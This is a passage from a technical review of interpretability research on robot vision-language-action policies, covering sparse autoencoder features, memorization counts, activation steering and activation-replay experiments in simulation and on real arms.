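Swann and colleagues steered the LIBERO model in simulation by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream at every position, from the tenth time step onward. They tested two features from layer 5 of the backbone, each on three tasks.

Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Turning it up made the robot approach the right object and hover over it without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the robot carries something, more strongly near the goal. Turning it up made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the goal. In a task to put alphabet soup in a basket, the arm ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

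Hovering fits the meaning of feature 128, but any disturbance that prevents a grasp might also leave the arm above the object. Skipping the grasp is harder to explain as a disturbance, because the robot has to move to a place it normally reaches later in the task. For both features, the study describes examples but doesn't report success counts or the effect of a random direction of the same size. The researchers add that many features with a clear meaning had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering. According to Grant and colleagues, in a later version of the study the researchers also changed which object a real robot chose when the instruction was empty.

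### What the percentages depend on

Thirty labels are a small basis for classifying thousands of features. When Swann and colleagues held out each labelled feature in turn, the LIBERO classifier made no mistakes and the DROID classifier made one. But a perfect score on 15 memorized features is compatible with a true error rate of up to 18%, and misclassifying 2% of memorized features would be enough to produce all 32 "general" LIBERO features. The labelled features were also the clear cases, so the rest are probably harder to classify.

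Because of an assumption built into the formula, a LIBERO feature that switches on exactly once in every episode scores −0.51 before the two smaller terms, so it counts as memorized unless it is very strong. A feature that marks the arm's home position at the start of an episode was classified as memorized for this reason, even though it was active in 73% of episodes. In DROID, a feature for grasping many kinds of lids was also classified as memorized, because lids are uncommon and the feature stays on for the whole episode. The researchers therefore think they have undercounted general features.

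They put most weight on the comparison between datasets, which they call "clear and definitive": more diverse training data gives more general features. But each dataset has its own formula for classifying features as general or memorized. A feature with an onset count of 1.5, coverage of 0.5, a run length of 0.2 and negligible strength scores −0.54 under the LIBERO formula and +0.30 under the DROID formula, so the same behaviour counts as memorized in one dataset and general in the other. Part of the gap between 98.4% and 94.9% may come from this. Comparing models within DROID avoids the problem, but the differences are tiny. The median probability of being general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 training steps to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 for a version trained with knowledge insulation, which stops the training of the action expert from altering the backbone.

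Memorization by the SAE could look much like memorization by the policy. Each dictionary had about 2,048 features, while the LIBERO data had 1,693 episodes from roughly 20 visual scenes and the DROID sample had 2,000 episodes. Since frames within an episode are nearly identical, an SAE can lower its loss by giving an episode a separate feature, even if the policy has not memorized that episode. The OpenVLA result may be an example. The paper names a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, but the recorded activations come from LIBERO-Goal. If that is not a misprint, the paper classified over 99% of the features as memorized even though the policy was not fine-tuned on those demonstrations.

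Counting features in the same backbone before robot training would help distinguish between these explanations. The closest control in the study is an SAE trained on a standard image encoder that was not trained on robot data. In the one episode shown, its features lacked the short bursts typical of general features. This suggests the bursts come from robot training, but it doesn't show where the memorized features come from.

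### What averaging over positions removes

Swann and colleagues average the activations across positions within each time step. They argue that a time step is the natural unit for robot data, since the robot takes one observation and acts on it. They also averaged to save storage, because keeping every position of one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for the DROID sample. But averaging gives small objects little weight. π0.5 has up to 768 image positions per time step, so an object that covers 15 of them contributes about 2% of the average, while the table and the walls contribute most of it. An SAE trained on such averages is likely to find features for whole scenes, which are the features that look memorized.

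The researchers also tried SAEs on less averaged data, with one vector per camera and one per word of the instruction. These SAEs were harder to interpret, and fewer than ten features per layer showed signs of being general.

Grant and colleagues tested a different average, taken over a whole chunk of actions, with a much more direct measure. They trained some SAEs on this average and others on single action positions, then replaced the policy's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the robot run in simulation. They used π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and three other VLAs called X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA.

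| Policy | Success with single-position SAE | Success with averaged SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

The averaged SAE for π0.5 took as input an average over the 50 actions in a chunk, which removed the differences between the first action and the last. The SAE reconstructed this average well, with an R² above 0.95, but that score does not measure what the averaging removed. Grant and colleagues say that the policy could no longer distinguish approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task. It is unclear why X-VLA does better with the average than without it.

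The collapse also depends on how the reconstruction goes back into the network. All of these results come from replacing the activation outright. When Grant and colleagues kept the original activation and wrote the reconstruction back as a residual, the collapse disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT. They report the same for X-VLA and GR00T, although the comparison above shows no collapse in either. This experiment shows that an SAE can pass the usual test and still lose something the robot needs. It doesn't invalidate Swann and colleagues' features, because they never replaced an activation when they steered, and they averaged over different positions.

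### Why a good reconstruction can ruin an action

A small reconstruction error can also ruin an action when SAEs are trained on single positions, without averaging. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) inserted such SAEs into OpenVLA, which completed 68% of LIBERO tasks without them. At layers 0, 16 and 24, the SAEs explained 91%, 99.9% and 99.8% of the variance, but success fell to zero or nearly zero. At the last layer, 31, success was 35%. In π0.5, success stayed at or above 95% with SAEs at every tested layer.

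Explained variance weights every direction in activation space equally, but the action may depend on only a few. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, one with a standard deviation of 10 that doesn't affect the action and one with a standard deviation of 1 that determines it. An SAE that reproduces the large part perfectly and replaces the small part with its average explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99%, but a robot acting on that reconstruction would make the same movement in every situation.

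*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* turns this point into a better measure. Let e be the reconstruction error and g the gradient of the log-probability of the correct action with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, the error changes that log-probability by e·g, so an error at right angles to g has no effect, however large. The measure is the average of (e·g)² over many examples. Featurizers trained to minimize this average, with a small weight on ordinary reconstruction error, had a lower R² but preserved action probabilities better.

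Jin et al. and Grant et al. both attribute the failures to OpenVLA's action tokens, because a small error can make the model select the wrong bin. But selecting an adjacent bin would change the arm's movement only slightly. In the failed runs, the commanded movement usually dropped to almost zero, which suggests larger errors. A robot that stays still receives nearly the same image again and gives the same command, so it remains stuck. Grant et al. note that SAEs work in OpenVLA-OFT, which is the same size but outputs continuous values. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because OpenVLA-OFT also differs in generating a whole chunk of actions in one pass.

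Errors can also add up over a run, which a test on recorded inputs would not detect. LIBERO episodes last about 160 time steps on average, so an SAE that shifted every movement by one millimetre in the same direction would displace the arm by about 16 centimetres unless the policy corrected for it.

### Tying features to events in the task

Swann and colleagues started from a feature's activity and looked for its meaning in the video. Jin and colleagues instead found the important moments in a task first, then looked for features that changed at those moments.

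The method picks out moments in each run by finding the smallest set of points on the gripper's path that, when joined by straight lines, reproduces the path to a set accuracy. This gives about four to seven moments per run. The method groups moments with similar images, gripper states and timing into one event, such as a grasp or a release, and drops events that occur in fewer than half of a task's runs. A feature scores highly if its activation spikes, steps up or steps down at an event. The method does not need a person to label any features, but it misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

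To test the scores, Jin and colleagues removed one feature at a time. They subtracted only that feature's contribution from the activation, which left the SAE's reconstruction error in place. For comparison, they also removed the features with the highest average activation near events or over the whole task, and random features from outside these top groups. Each number below is the success rate averaged over the top three or five features of a ranking.

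| Policy and layer | No change | Event score | Activity near events | Activity in whole task | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

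In OpenVLA, the event score found features that matter more than the most active ones. Removing a feature changes the activation in proportion to the feature's strength, so the size of the change can't explain this result. Size could explain much more in π0.5's action expert, where all three rankings choose highly active features and removing almost any of them stops the robot. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the expert is sensitive in general, not that these features represent events. Grant and colleagues found much the same. At most layers of π0.5's expert, at least 40% of their removals cut the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, compared with under 10% at nearly every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA.

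Removing any single feature from π0.5's backbone had little effect, although Swann and colleagues had changed the robot's behaviour by adding directions to it. These results can both hold if several features carry the same information, because removing one then does little, while a strong push along one direction can still override the rest. Jin and colleagues left out the last backbone layer because π0.5 discards its output, which also explains why steering there had exactly zero effect when Swann and colleagues tried it. The memorized features that Swann and colleagues counted at that layer therefore have no influence on the robot through that output.

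In another test, features chosen for their link to events in one task reduced success on other tasks in the same LIBERO group almost as much as on the original task. The features with the largest effects seem to belong to movements that many tasks share, even though most features may be specific to a few episodes. Tasks within a group resemble each other, so this is evidence of sharing only among similar tasks.

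Success rates don't capture smaller changes in how the robot moves. Jin and colleagues scaled single features in the action expert and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. Raising one feature to 1.5 times its normal strength made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and another feature in a different task added 7.2 centimetres. The robot completed all 50 of these trials. The first feature came from the random sample, not a ranking, so the event score is not a reliable guide to what a feature can control.

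They also tried this on a real arm told to approach either red or yellow bags of chips. Suppressing features at layer 17 of the action expert left the gripper farther from the correct bags, and results at earlier layers were noisier. They kept the changes small because in simulation the policy went from normal behaviour to collapse over a narrow range of intervention strengths.

### Policies that also predict the future

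If a VLA mostly stores demonstrations, a policy that has to predict what happens next might learn something more general. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared three VLAs with four world-action models, which learn to predict actions along with future images or internal representations of those images. LingBot-VA predicts the future before choosing an action, and Cosmos Policy predicts both together. FastWAM and VLA-JEPA predict the future only during training.

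The researchers trained SAEs at or near the last layer and added three statistics to the four from Swann and colleagues. The new statistics measure how closely a feature's direction resembles later activations, how long the feature stays active, and how well it predicts upcoming actions. A classifier trained on hand-checked examples then sorted the features into memorized, reactive (responding to the current situation) and predictive.

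| Policy | Activations | Memorized | Reactive | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | current image | 64.1% | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| X-VLA | current image | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | current image | 83.7% | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | predicted future | 80.0% | 14.1% | 5.9% |
| LingBot-VA | current image | 10.3% | 72.7% | 17.0% |
| LingBot-VA | predicted future | 5.0% | 41.8% | 53.2% |
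| VLA-JEPA | current image | 76.0% | 10.8% | 13.2% |

For π0.5 on LIBERO, the share of features classed as memorized is 64% here but was 97% to 98% in the earlier study. The studies used different layers, labels and classifiers, so their percentages can't be compared. A policy can also have a high memorized share and still perform well on the benchmark. X-VLA completed 95.8% of its LIBERO trials with 99.4% of its image features classed as memorized. Cosmos Policy completed 98.0% of its trials.

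The "predictive" label is open to doubt because robot data change slowly. A feature that helps reconstruct the current activation will usually resemble the next one too, and a feature that stays on for long periods scores well whether or not it anticipates anything. Some predictive features did become active shortly before a new phase of the task began, which is better evidence of prediction.

Mai and colleagues suggest that predictive features help explain why world-action models handle objects more cleanly, but their figures fit this poorly. Cosmos Policy disturbed other objects least, moving them about a fourteenth as far as LingBot-VA did, although it had far fewer predictive features. FastWAM disturbed them as much as π0.5. LingBot-VA's result comes only from the longest LIBERO tasks, which makes the comparison even harder. The researchers describe their evidence as associative, and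 they did not change any feature to test its effect. Predicting the future is also slow. LingBot-VA typically took 4.7 seconds to produce a chunk of actions, compared with 0.1 seconds for π0.5.

### Blocks instead of single directions

Tiling could also make features look memorized, because a feature that covers only a small range of gripper positions may be active in few episodes. Block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), which Fel, Kowal and Byun describe for vision models, are meant to avoid tiling. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* compares BSFs with SAEs on VLAs, using about 52 million activations from 45,344 DROID episodes. It keeps every image patch, word and posture value separate, so averaging affects neither method. The BSF could use an average of 21 three-dimensional blocks, and the SAE could use 63 single directions.

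Several blocks represent information that a robot needs. One in π0.5 varies with the gripper's position, although the policy receives only joint angles. Another responds to containers in both the camera images and the instruction, with different parts of the block representing different kinds of container. In MolmoAct2, another open VLA, a block tracks the opening of the gripper and distinguishes its two sides, which the SAE represents with separate features. On average, the best single block also predicted ten measures of the robot's state and progress better than the best SAE direction did, especially from the middle layers onward. This comparison favors the block, which provides three numbers for prediction rather than one.

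In the main test, the researchers tried to redirect MolmoAct2 from the object named in its instruction to a different one. They used an automatic search to find a small set of features that, when changed, moved the planned path at least 75% as far as patching the full activation did. They then changed the same features in new cases and measured recovery, the share of the patching effect that the features reproduced.

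| What the change affects | BSF blocks | BSF recovery | SAE directions | SAE recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The object's name, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The target's position, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The study describes the BSF changes as more compact for names and images. They do use fewer features, but 20.4 blocks contain about 61 dimensions, compared with 36 for the SAE. The SAE's changes to the image patches therefore used fewer dimensions, and they also transferred better to new cases.

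The BSF did better than the SAE when the robot carried out the whole task. The robot was instructed to pick up one object and put it in a basket, and a fixed change at the object's name redirected the policy to a second object. Over 60 trials for each method, the robot went for the second object in 100% of trials with the BSF and 88.3% with the SAE, and put it in the basket in 93.3% and 75.0%. The BSF led on basket placements in all six directions (three pairs of objects, each tested both ways), by one to four trials out of ten. The largest gap was in redirecting the robot from a towel to a mouse, where the BSF succeeded in eight trials and the SAE in four.

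Each method used one fixed set of features per direction, so the 60 trials amount to six tests of how well each method finds features. These tests consistently favour the BSF, but they cover only three pairs of objects. The study concludes that BSFs are not always better.

### Removing a skill by masking its training data

The same study used a feature to find out which demonstrations had taught π0.5 to recover from a missed grasp, which it normally does by opening the gripper and trying again. The researchers labelled 81 time steps of recovery and 25 of successful grasps in their own recordings. One block at layer 9 was active in 56 of the recovery steps and none of the successful grasps.

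They then searched all of DROID for stretches where this block was strongly active and found some in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes. They trained the policy again from the base version of π0.5, and this time kept the images but ignored the training loss for any action chunk that overlapped such a stretch. This removed 1.38% of the action tokens from training. For comparison, they masked similar amounts of data chosen at random or by other methods of finding relevant frames.

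An experimenter tested recovery by closing the gripper by hand before a grasp and timing how long the policy took to reopen it. Success was measured in ordinary trials without this interference.

| Frames masked | Time to reopen | Success in ordinary trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.13 s | 90% |
| Random | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Most similar to known recoveries | 3.45 s | 100% |
| Along a difference of averages | 5.01 s | 65% |
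| By estimated influence on recovery | 5.74 s | 100% |
| By the BSF feature | 12.93 s | 100% |

These times are averages over 15 trials. The paper's text instead reports an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials, so the delay grew either fourfold or 7.5-fold. In both versions, the BSF feature did much better than the other methods, and performance on the normal task did not drop.

The experiment tests a feature's label in a way that steering cannot, because the researchers used the label to predict what a newly trained policy would fail to learn. It doesn't show that the feature had to be a block, since no SAE feature was among the alternatives. Two of the alternatives also worked from averaged activations, which put them at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to blocks. For this one skill, though, the experiment gives a more concrete answer than any count of features. The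 recovery examples were spread over thousands of episodes, so π0.5 did not learn to recover by memorizing a few demonstrations, although the skill depended heavily on a very small part of the data.

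## Interventions while the robot is moving, in simulation and on real arms

Researchers can test an edit to a robot policy in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, they feed the policy recorded camera images and compare its commands with and without the edit. In a closed-loop test, the robot carries out the edited policy's commands, so the edit also affects the images the policy receives next.

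Open-loop and closed-loop tests of the same intervention can give very different impressions. An upward shift of 2 millimetres in every command looks small in an open-loop test but could add up to 30 centimetres over 150 steps. If the policy corrects a tenth of its height error at each step, however, the arm settles only 2 centimetres too high. Running the robot shows whether the error keeps growing or levels off, and whether the robot still completes the task.

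Closed-loop tests take more time and compute because each episode gives only one success or failure. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%, and telling 80% from 90% reliably takes about 200 episodes per condition. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 simulated episodes, using about 10,000 GPU-hours, but only about 200 real-arm trials of their main intervention and its controls.

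### Steering with units named by words

The method of Häon and colleagues needs no data for choosing what to edit. The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum,

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + … ,

where each unit has a fixed vector v and a strength m that depends on the input. As in the logit lens, the tokens that score highest for v serve as the unit's label. OpenVLA has about 352,000 such units. To steer the robot, the researchers pick a cluster of units with similar labels and set all their strengths to the same number α, whatever the camera shows.

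The study tested "fast" and "slow" clusters on ten long LIBERO tasks, with 10 or 20 units per cluster and α between 2 and 20. The gripper's displacement was on average 27.7% larger with the fast clusters than with the slow ones. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so at least one comparison seems to have gone slightly in the opposite direction. The study reports how far the gripper moved, but not how often the robot completed the tasks.

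The effect also depended on the layer. Clusters labelled "up" had almost no effect in the first half of OpenVLA's layers (an average displacement of 0.007) but a clear effect in the second half (0.086).

Häon and colleagues then fine-tuned π0-FAST for a UR5 arm on two tasks. In one, the robot carried a toy penguin to a basket, and the demonstrations varied in how high it lifted the toy. In the other, it carried a toy seal to a plate, and the demonstrations varied in speed. The training instructions never mentioned height or speed. For each intervention, the researchers set six units to a strength of 10. They compared this with making no edit, editing six random units, and adding words to the instruction, such as "low place penguin in basket".

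Over ten trials per condition, the "low" units gave the lowest paths and the "slow" units gave the smallest movements. The "high", "fast" and random units made little difference. Adding words to the instruction had a weaker effect than intervening on the units. The clusters are also more mixed than their names suggest. One of the six "low" units also had "high" and "medium" among its top tokens, and two of the "fast" units were about risk.

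Only the height test was closed loop. In the speed test, the researchers calculated commands for every condition at each step, but the robot carried out only the unedited ones. The comparison is fair because every condition received the same images, but it doesn't show whether a robot steered to move slowly would still deliver the seal.

The method requires a vocabulary for labeling the units. OpenVLA and π0-FAST have one that covers both words and actions. π0.5's action expert has none, but the model's backbone has a text vocabulary, which Buurmeijer and colleagues used to apply the method to π0.5, with mixed results.

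### Why a fixed push goes wrong

A constant steering strength doesn't adjust to what the robot has already done. If the aim is to lift a mug higher, the push should weaken once the mug is high enough, but a fixed α keeps pushing. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a fixed push raises the arm until it hits the top of the microwave that the mug should go into. On LIBERO, OpenVLA completed 71.4% of tasks without steering and as little as 1.8% with strong fixed steering.

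Their remedy comes from ordinary control engineering. At each time step t they measure the error e, which is the target height minus the current height, and set the strength of the chosen units to

α(t) = K₁e(t) + K₂[e(0) + … + e(t)] + K₃[e(t) − e(t−1)].

The first term increases with the arm's distance from the target. The second builds up if an error persists, and the third damps sudden changes. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ weight the three terms, and α stays between 0 and 20. With this controller, the success rate stayed close to the unsteered level.

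A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, reached 73.9% when steering height and 76.1% when steering speed. Its reward included task success as well as steering, so part of the gain over the unsteered policy may come from learning to help with the task in general.

Feedback matters even more for speed than for height. OpenVLA computes each command from a single image, which doesn't show how fast the arm is moving, so speed has to be measured outside the network, over several steps. Babu and colleagues therefore use the units to change the motion, and their method doesn't require the network to represent speed.

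### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

Buurmeijer and colleagues adjust the edit by reading the network itself. They call their linear probe an observer. It estimates a property ξ, such as the height of the lift, from the average activation x over all positions in one layer of the backbone:

ξ̂ = w·x + b.

The researchers choose an acceptable range for ξ. If the estimate falls inside it, they change nothing. If it is below the minimum, they look for the smallest vector u, measured by ‖u‖², that brings the estimate up to the minimum. The solution is

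u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) w/‖w‖²,

and the same formula with ξ_max applies when the estimate is too high. They then add u to the activation at every position. For example, if w is (3, 4), the estimated lift is 0.05 metres and the minimum is 0.20, then u is 0.15 × (3, 4)/25, or (0.018, 0.024). Multiplying this by w gives exactly the missing 0.15.

The formula guarantees only that the probe's estimate ends up in the range. The researchers tested whether the robot's behaviour also changes to match, with π0.5 in LIBERO and on a real arm of the type used for DROID. They ran 100 rollouts per condition in simulation and 50 on the real arm.

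| Preferred behaviour | No edit | Reworded instruction | Word-labelled units | Smallest edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose banana over metal fork for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose glass over plastic bowl for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

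The robot picked up the mug in every trial, so the edit changed its grasp without making it fail. In the blender and oven tasks, the researchers recorded only which object the robot handled and did not test the rest of the task.

The edit seems to bias a choice the policy was already making. Without it, π0.5 picked the banana about half the time, and Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the probes on those same unedited rollouts. If the banana always lay on the left in those rollouts, the "banana" probe could be detecting position instead of the object.

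Interpreting the network may be unnecessary for simple limits on motion. The researchers also required the robot to lift objects by less than 10 centimetres or more than 20. Their edit kept many more rollouts within these limits than the unmodified policy, but so did clipping the commanded motion directly. Drawing up to 100 candidate chunks and picking the best one satisfied the limits less than 10% of the time and made the model almost seven times slower. The edit added about 1% to the running time.

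### Steering world-action models

World-action models, which predict the future as well as actions, can fail when the camera moves or its image becomes noisy. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such failures by steering the model's activations. To find a direction for image noise, they subtracted the activations for noisy images from those for clean ones. For changes in the gripper's starting position, they compared successful and failed rollouts.

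The simplest approach adds the average difference at a fixed strength. The researchers' own method, WA-LQR, uses a standard technique from control theory, the linear quadratic regulator. It compresses each activation to 64 numbers and treats the network's layers as the steps of a process to be controlled. If δz is the distance from the desired activation at layer l and δu is the correction there, it minimises the sum over layers of

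δzᵀQδz + δuᵀRδu, with δz at layer l + 1 equal to Aδz + Bδu.

Q sets the penalty for missing the target and R the penalty for large corrections. The matrices A and B approximate how a small change in one layer affects the next. This works because small changes pass through these layers almost linearly. The feedback runs from layer to layer within one pass through the network, so the controller receives no sensor readings of the arm's position.

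Hong and colleagues tested three models on LIBERO tasks: Cosmos Policy (30 trials per task), LingBot-VA (20 trials per task) and DiT4DiT, which has separate networks for video and action.

| Model and disturbance | No steering | Fixed strength | WA-LQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmos Policy, camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos Policy, gripper start | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
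| DiT4DiT, gripper start | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper start | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Most averages have a standard error of four or five percentage points. The gains for image noise in Cosmos Policy and DiT4DiT are far larger than that, while those for camera angle and gripper position in Cosmos Policy are a little over two standard errors of the difference. The 67.3% for fixed strength is also the best result from eight settings the researchers tried on those same tasks. Raising the strength from that setting's 0.1 to 0.15 cut success to 32.6%, and at 0.2 the robot failed every trial.

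Steering LingBot-VA produced no gains larger than the margin of error, and fixed steering under image noise made its performance much worse. Hong and colleagues had predicted this by projecting activations onto three dimensions and checking whether a flat surface could separate the disturbed inputs from the normal ones. The separation was good in the other two models but poor in LingBot-VA. Across tasks and models, better separation was associated with larger gains from steering.

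This makes the separation test a useful check before steering, though the comparison was not equally fair to LingBot-VA. A direction found on one task helps only on tasks where the model represents the disturbance in a similar way. The researchers found no such groups of tasks for LingBot-VA, so they reused the groups from Cosmos Policy. Steering LingBot-VA's video network instead of its action network gave the same averages.

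### Replaying one task during another

The methods so far make small changes. Grant and colleagues instead replace a large part of the computation. They record a policy's activations H while it completes task A, then start task B, with its own scene and instruction, and overwrite the activations at every time step t:

H_B(t) ← H_A(t).

The intervention covers layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert, at all 50 action positions. The reasoning is that if the robot represents the task in terms of objects, it should find those objects in the new scene, whereas if it has memorised a path, it should repeat the movements of task A.

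To decide which task the robot followed, they compare its command a with the commands from unedited runs of both tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B).

The cosine is 1 for movements in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, so a positive Δ means the command is closer to task A. When both tasks call for nearly the same movement, Δ is close to zero and gives little information about which task the command follows. The main measure, the override rate, is therefore the share of cases in which Δ is positive, after excluding those where it lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The paper sometimes describes this rate as a share of time steps and sometimes as a share of episodes.

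| Policy | Episodes | Override, near-ties excluded | Override, near-ties counted | Success at task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | not reported | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Excluding near-ties makes no difference for π0.5, where they are only 0.3% of steps, but it makes a large difference for X-VLA, where they are 60%. Almost all of X-VLA's other steps favour task A, so task A's share is about 40% when near-ties are included. This lower figure mostly reflects steps where the measure didn't distinguish the tasks, and doesn't mean that X-VLA went back to task B.

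GR00T's override rate depends more on the choice of measure than on near-ties. The rate fell from 57.0% to 6.7%, with near-ties counted, when Grant and colleagues compared the gripper's velocity instead of the commands. Only 5.6% of steps were near-ties in velocity, too few to explain the drop.

The 52.1% figure for SmolVLA is the average of two experiments. Overwriting its action expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, and overwriting its vision-language backbone gave 25.6%. Since the π0.5 figure comes from the expert alone, 78.6% is the fairer comparison. The intervention was also weaker in SmolVLA, because it replaced only what the feed-forward part of each layer added to the residual stream. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its backbone and expert alternate, but this difference in method could explain some of it.

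### How much of the result follows from the method

Layer 17 is the last layer of π0.5's action expert, followed only by the output step that turns the vectors into commands. Overwriting every action position there removes whatever the network had computed about the new scene, so the commands can depend only on the recording. The intervention is therefore close to playing back recorded movements, which would go to the old positions regardless of how the policy represents objects.

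The details of flow matching confirm this. During the recording, the expert's steps add up to the recorded action minus the recorded noise. If the new run starts from different noise, it therefore ends at

recorded action + (new noise − recorded noise).

When Grant and colleagues started from the recorded noise, the output matched the recorded action exactly. Their main simulations did not start from the recorded noise, which added a random error to every command. In two examples, this error was two to three and a half times the size of the action. It may explain some of the failures at task B, but it matters less for the override rate, which uses only the direction of movement over many steps.

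They injected random vectors of the same length to test whether any large disturbance would produce the same result. Over 200 episodes, the override rate was 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This shows that the content of the recording matters, but it doesn't rule out that the injection only plays back recorded movements.

The override rate is a lenient measure, since it only fell from 100% to 87.0% when the researchers injected the recorded steps in random order. Comparing the shapes of whole paths is stricter. By that comparison, 87.0% of 338 episodes were closer to task A, but only 11 of the 24 episodes in the longest tasks were.

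Grant and colleagues also mixed recorded activations into the live ones instead of replacing them. With a quarter of the recording in the mix, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, and with half, 34 did. They interpret this as a gradual bias. But the mixing happens in two layers in a row, so if the layers act roughly linearly, a setting of one half leaves only about a quarter of the live activation, and a setting of one quarter leaves 56%. The robot therefore changed tasks at about the point where the recording began to make up most of the mix, as it would if the two commands were averaged.

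### The same test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks for a UR10e arm. Without interventions, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They then instructed it to put a soft toy in a bowl while injecting activations from stacking a grey block on a blue one, and also did the reverse. This time they reused the recorded noise.

| Condition | Block stacking injected | Soft toy task injected |
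| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of equal length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The numbers are counts of trials in which the robot carried out the injected task. In the eight exceptions, the arm first reached for the toy, as the injected task required, but failed to grip it.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its place in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old coordinates and closed its gripper there. When they swapped two blocks, the robot stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned motor programs tied to coordinates in the workspace.

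In the control trials, which used no injection, the same policy reached the object after it had moved by 10 to 15 centimetres. The policy lost that ability when the recording replaced its own last layers. The 50 trials are good evidence that these layers hold specific movements, but they don't show that the unedited policy ignores where objects are.

Tests without any injection are better evidence of memorised positions. Grant and colleagues cite results from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects in LIBERO scenes, where π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own simulations, π0.5 failed one LIBERO task from all 25 starting layouts in one group, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the two neighbouring groups.

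### Taking away the instruction

A policy that has memorised what to do in each scene may not need an instruction. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with an empty one and ran the policies on two groups of LIBERO tasks. In the Object group, the scene is usually enough to identify the task. The ten tasks in the Goal group share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them.

| Policy | Object, correct instruction | Object, empty | Goal, correct instruction | Goal, empty |
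| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

When the scene identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds almost as often without the instruction, but π0.5 loses about two thirds of its successes and SmolVLA loses all of them. A version of SmolVLA trained on a different benchmark, MetaWorld, had a success rate of 82% on easy tasks without the instruction, compared with 85% with it. In the Goal group, every policy tested depends on the instruction.

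Even where behaviour changed little, linear probes on late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. This is another case of information that is decodable but often unused. The test is easy, though, because an empty instruction differs from a normal one at every text position, so high accuracy doesn't show that the network represents what the instruction means.

Two other results suggest that π0.5 uses language shallowly. When told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Replacing the object's name in an instruction had no statistically significant effect on where the gripper ended up. But π0.5 completes 93% of the Goal tasks when it gets the right instruction, so complete instructions must help it choose what to do. It may recognise familiar sentences as a whole without using the individual words much.

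### Objects or coordinates

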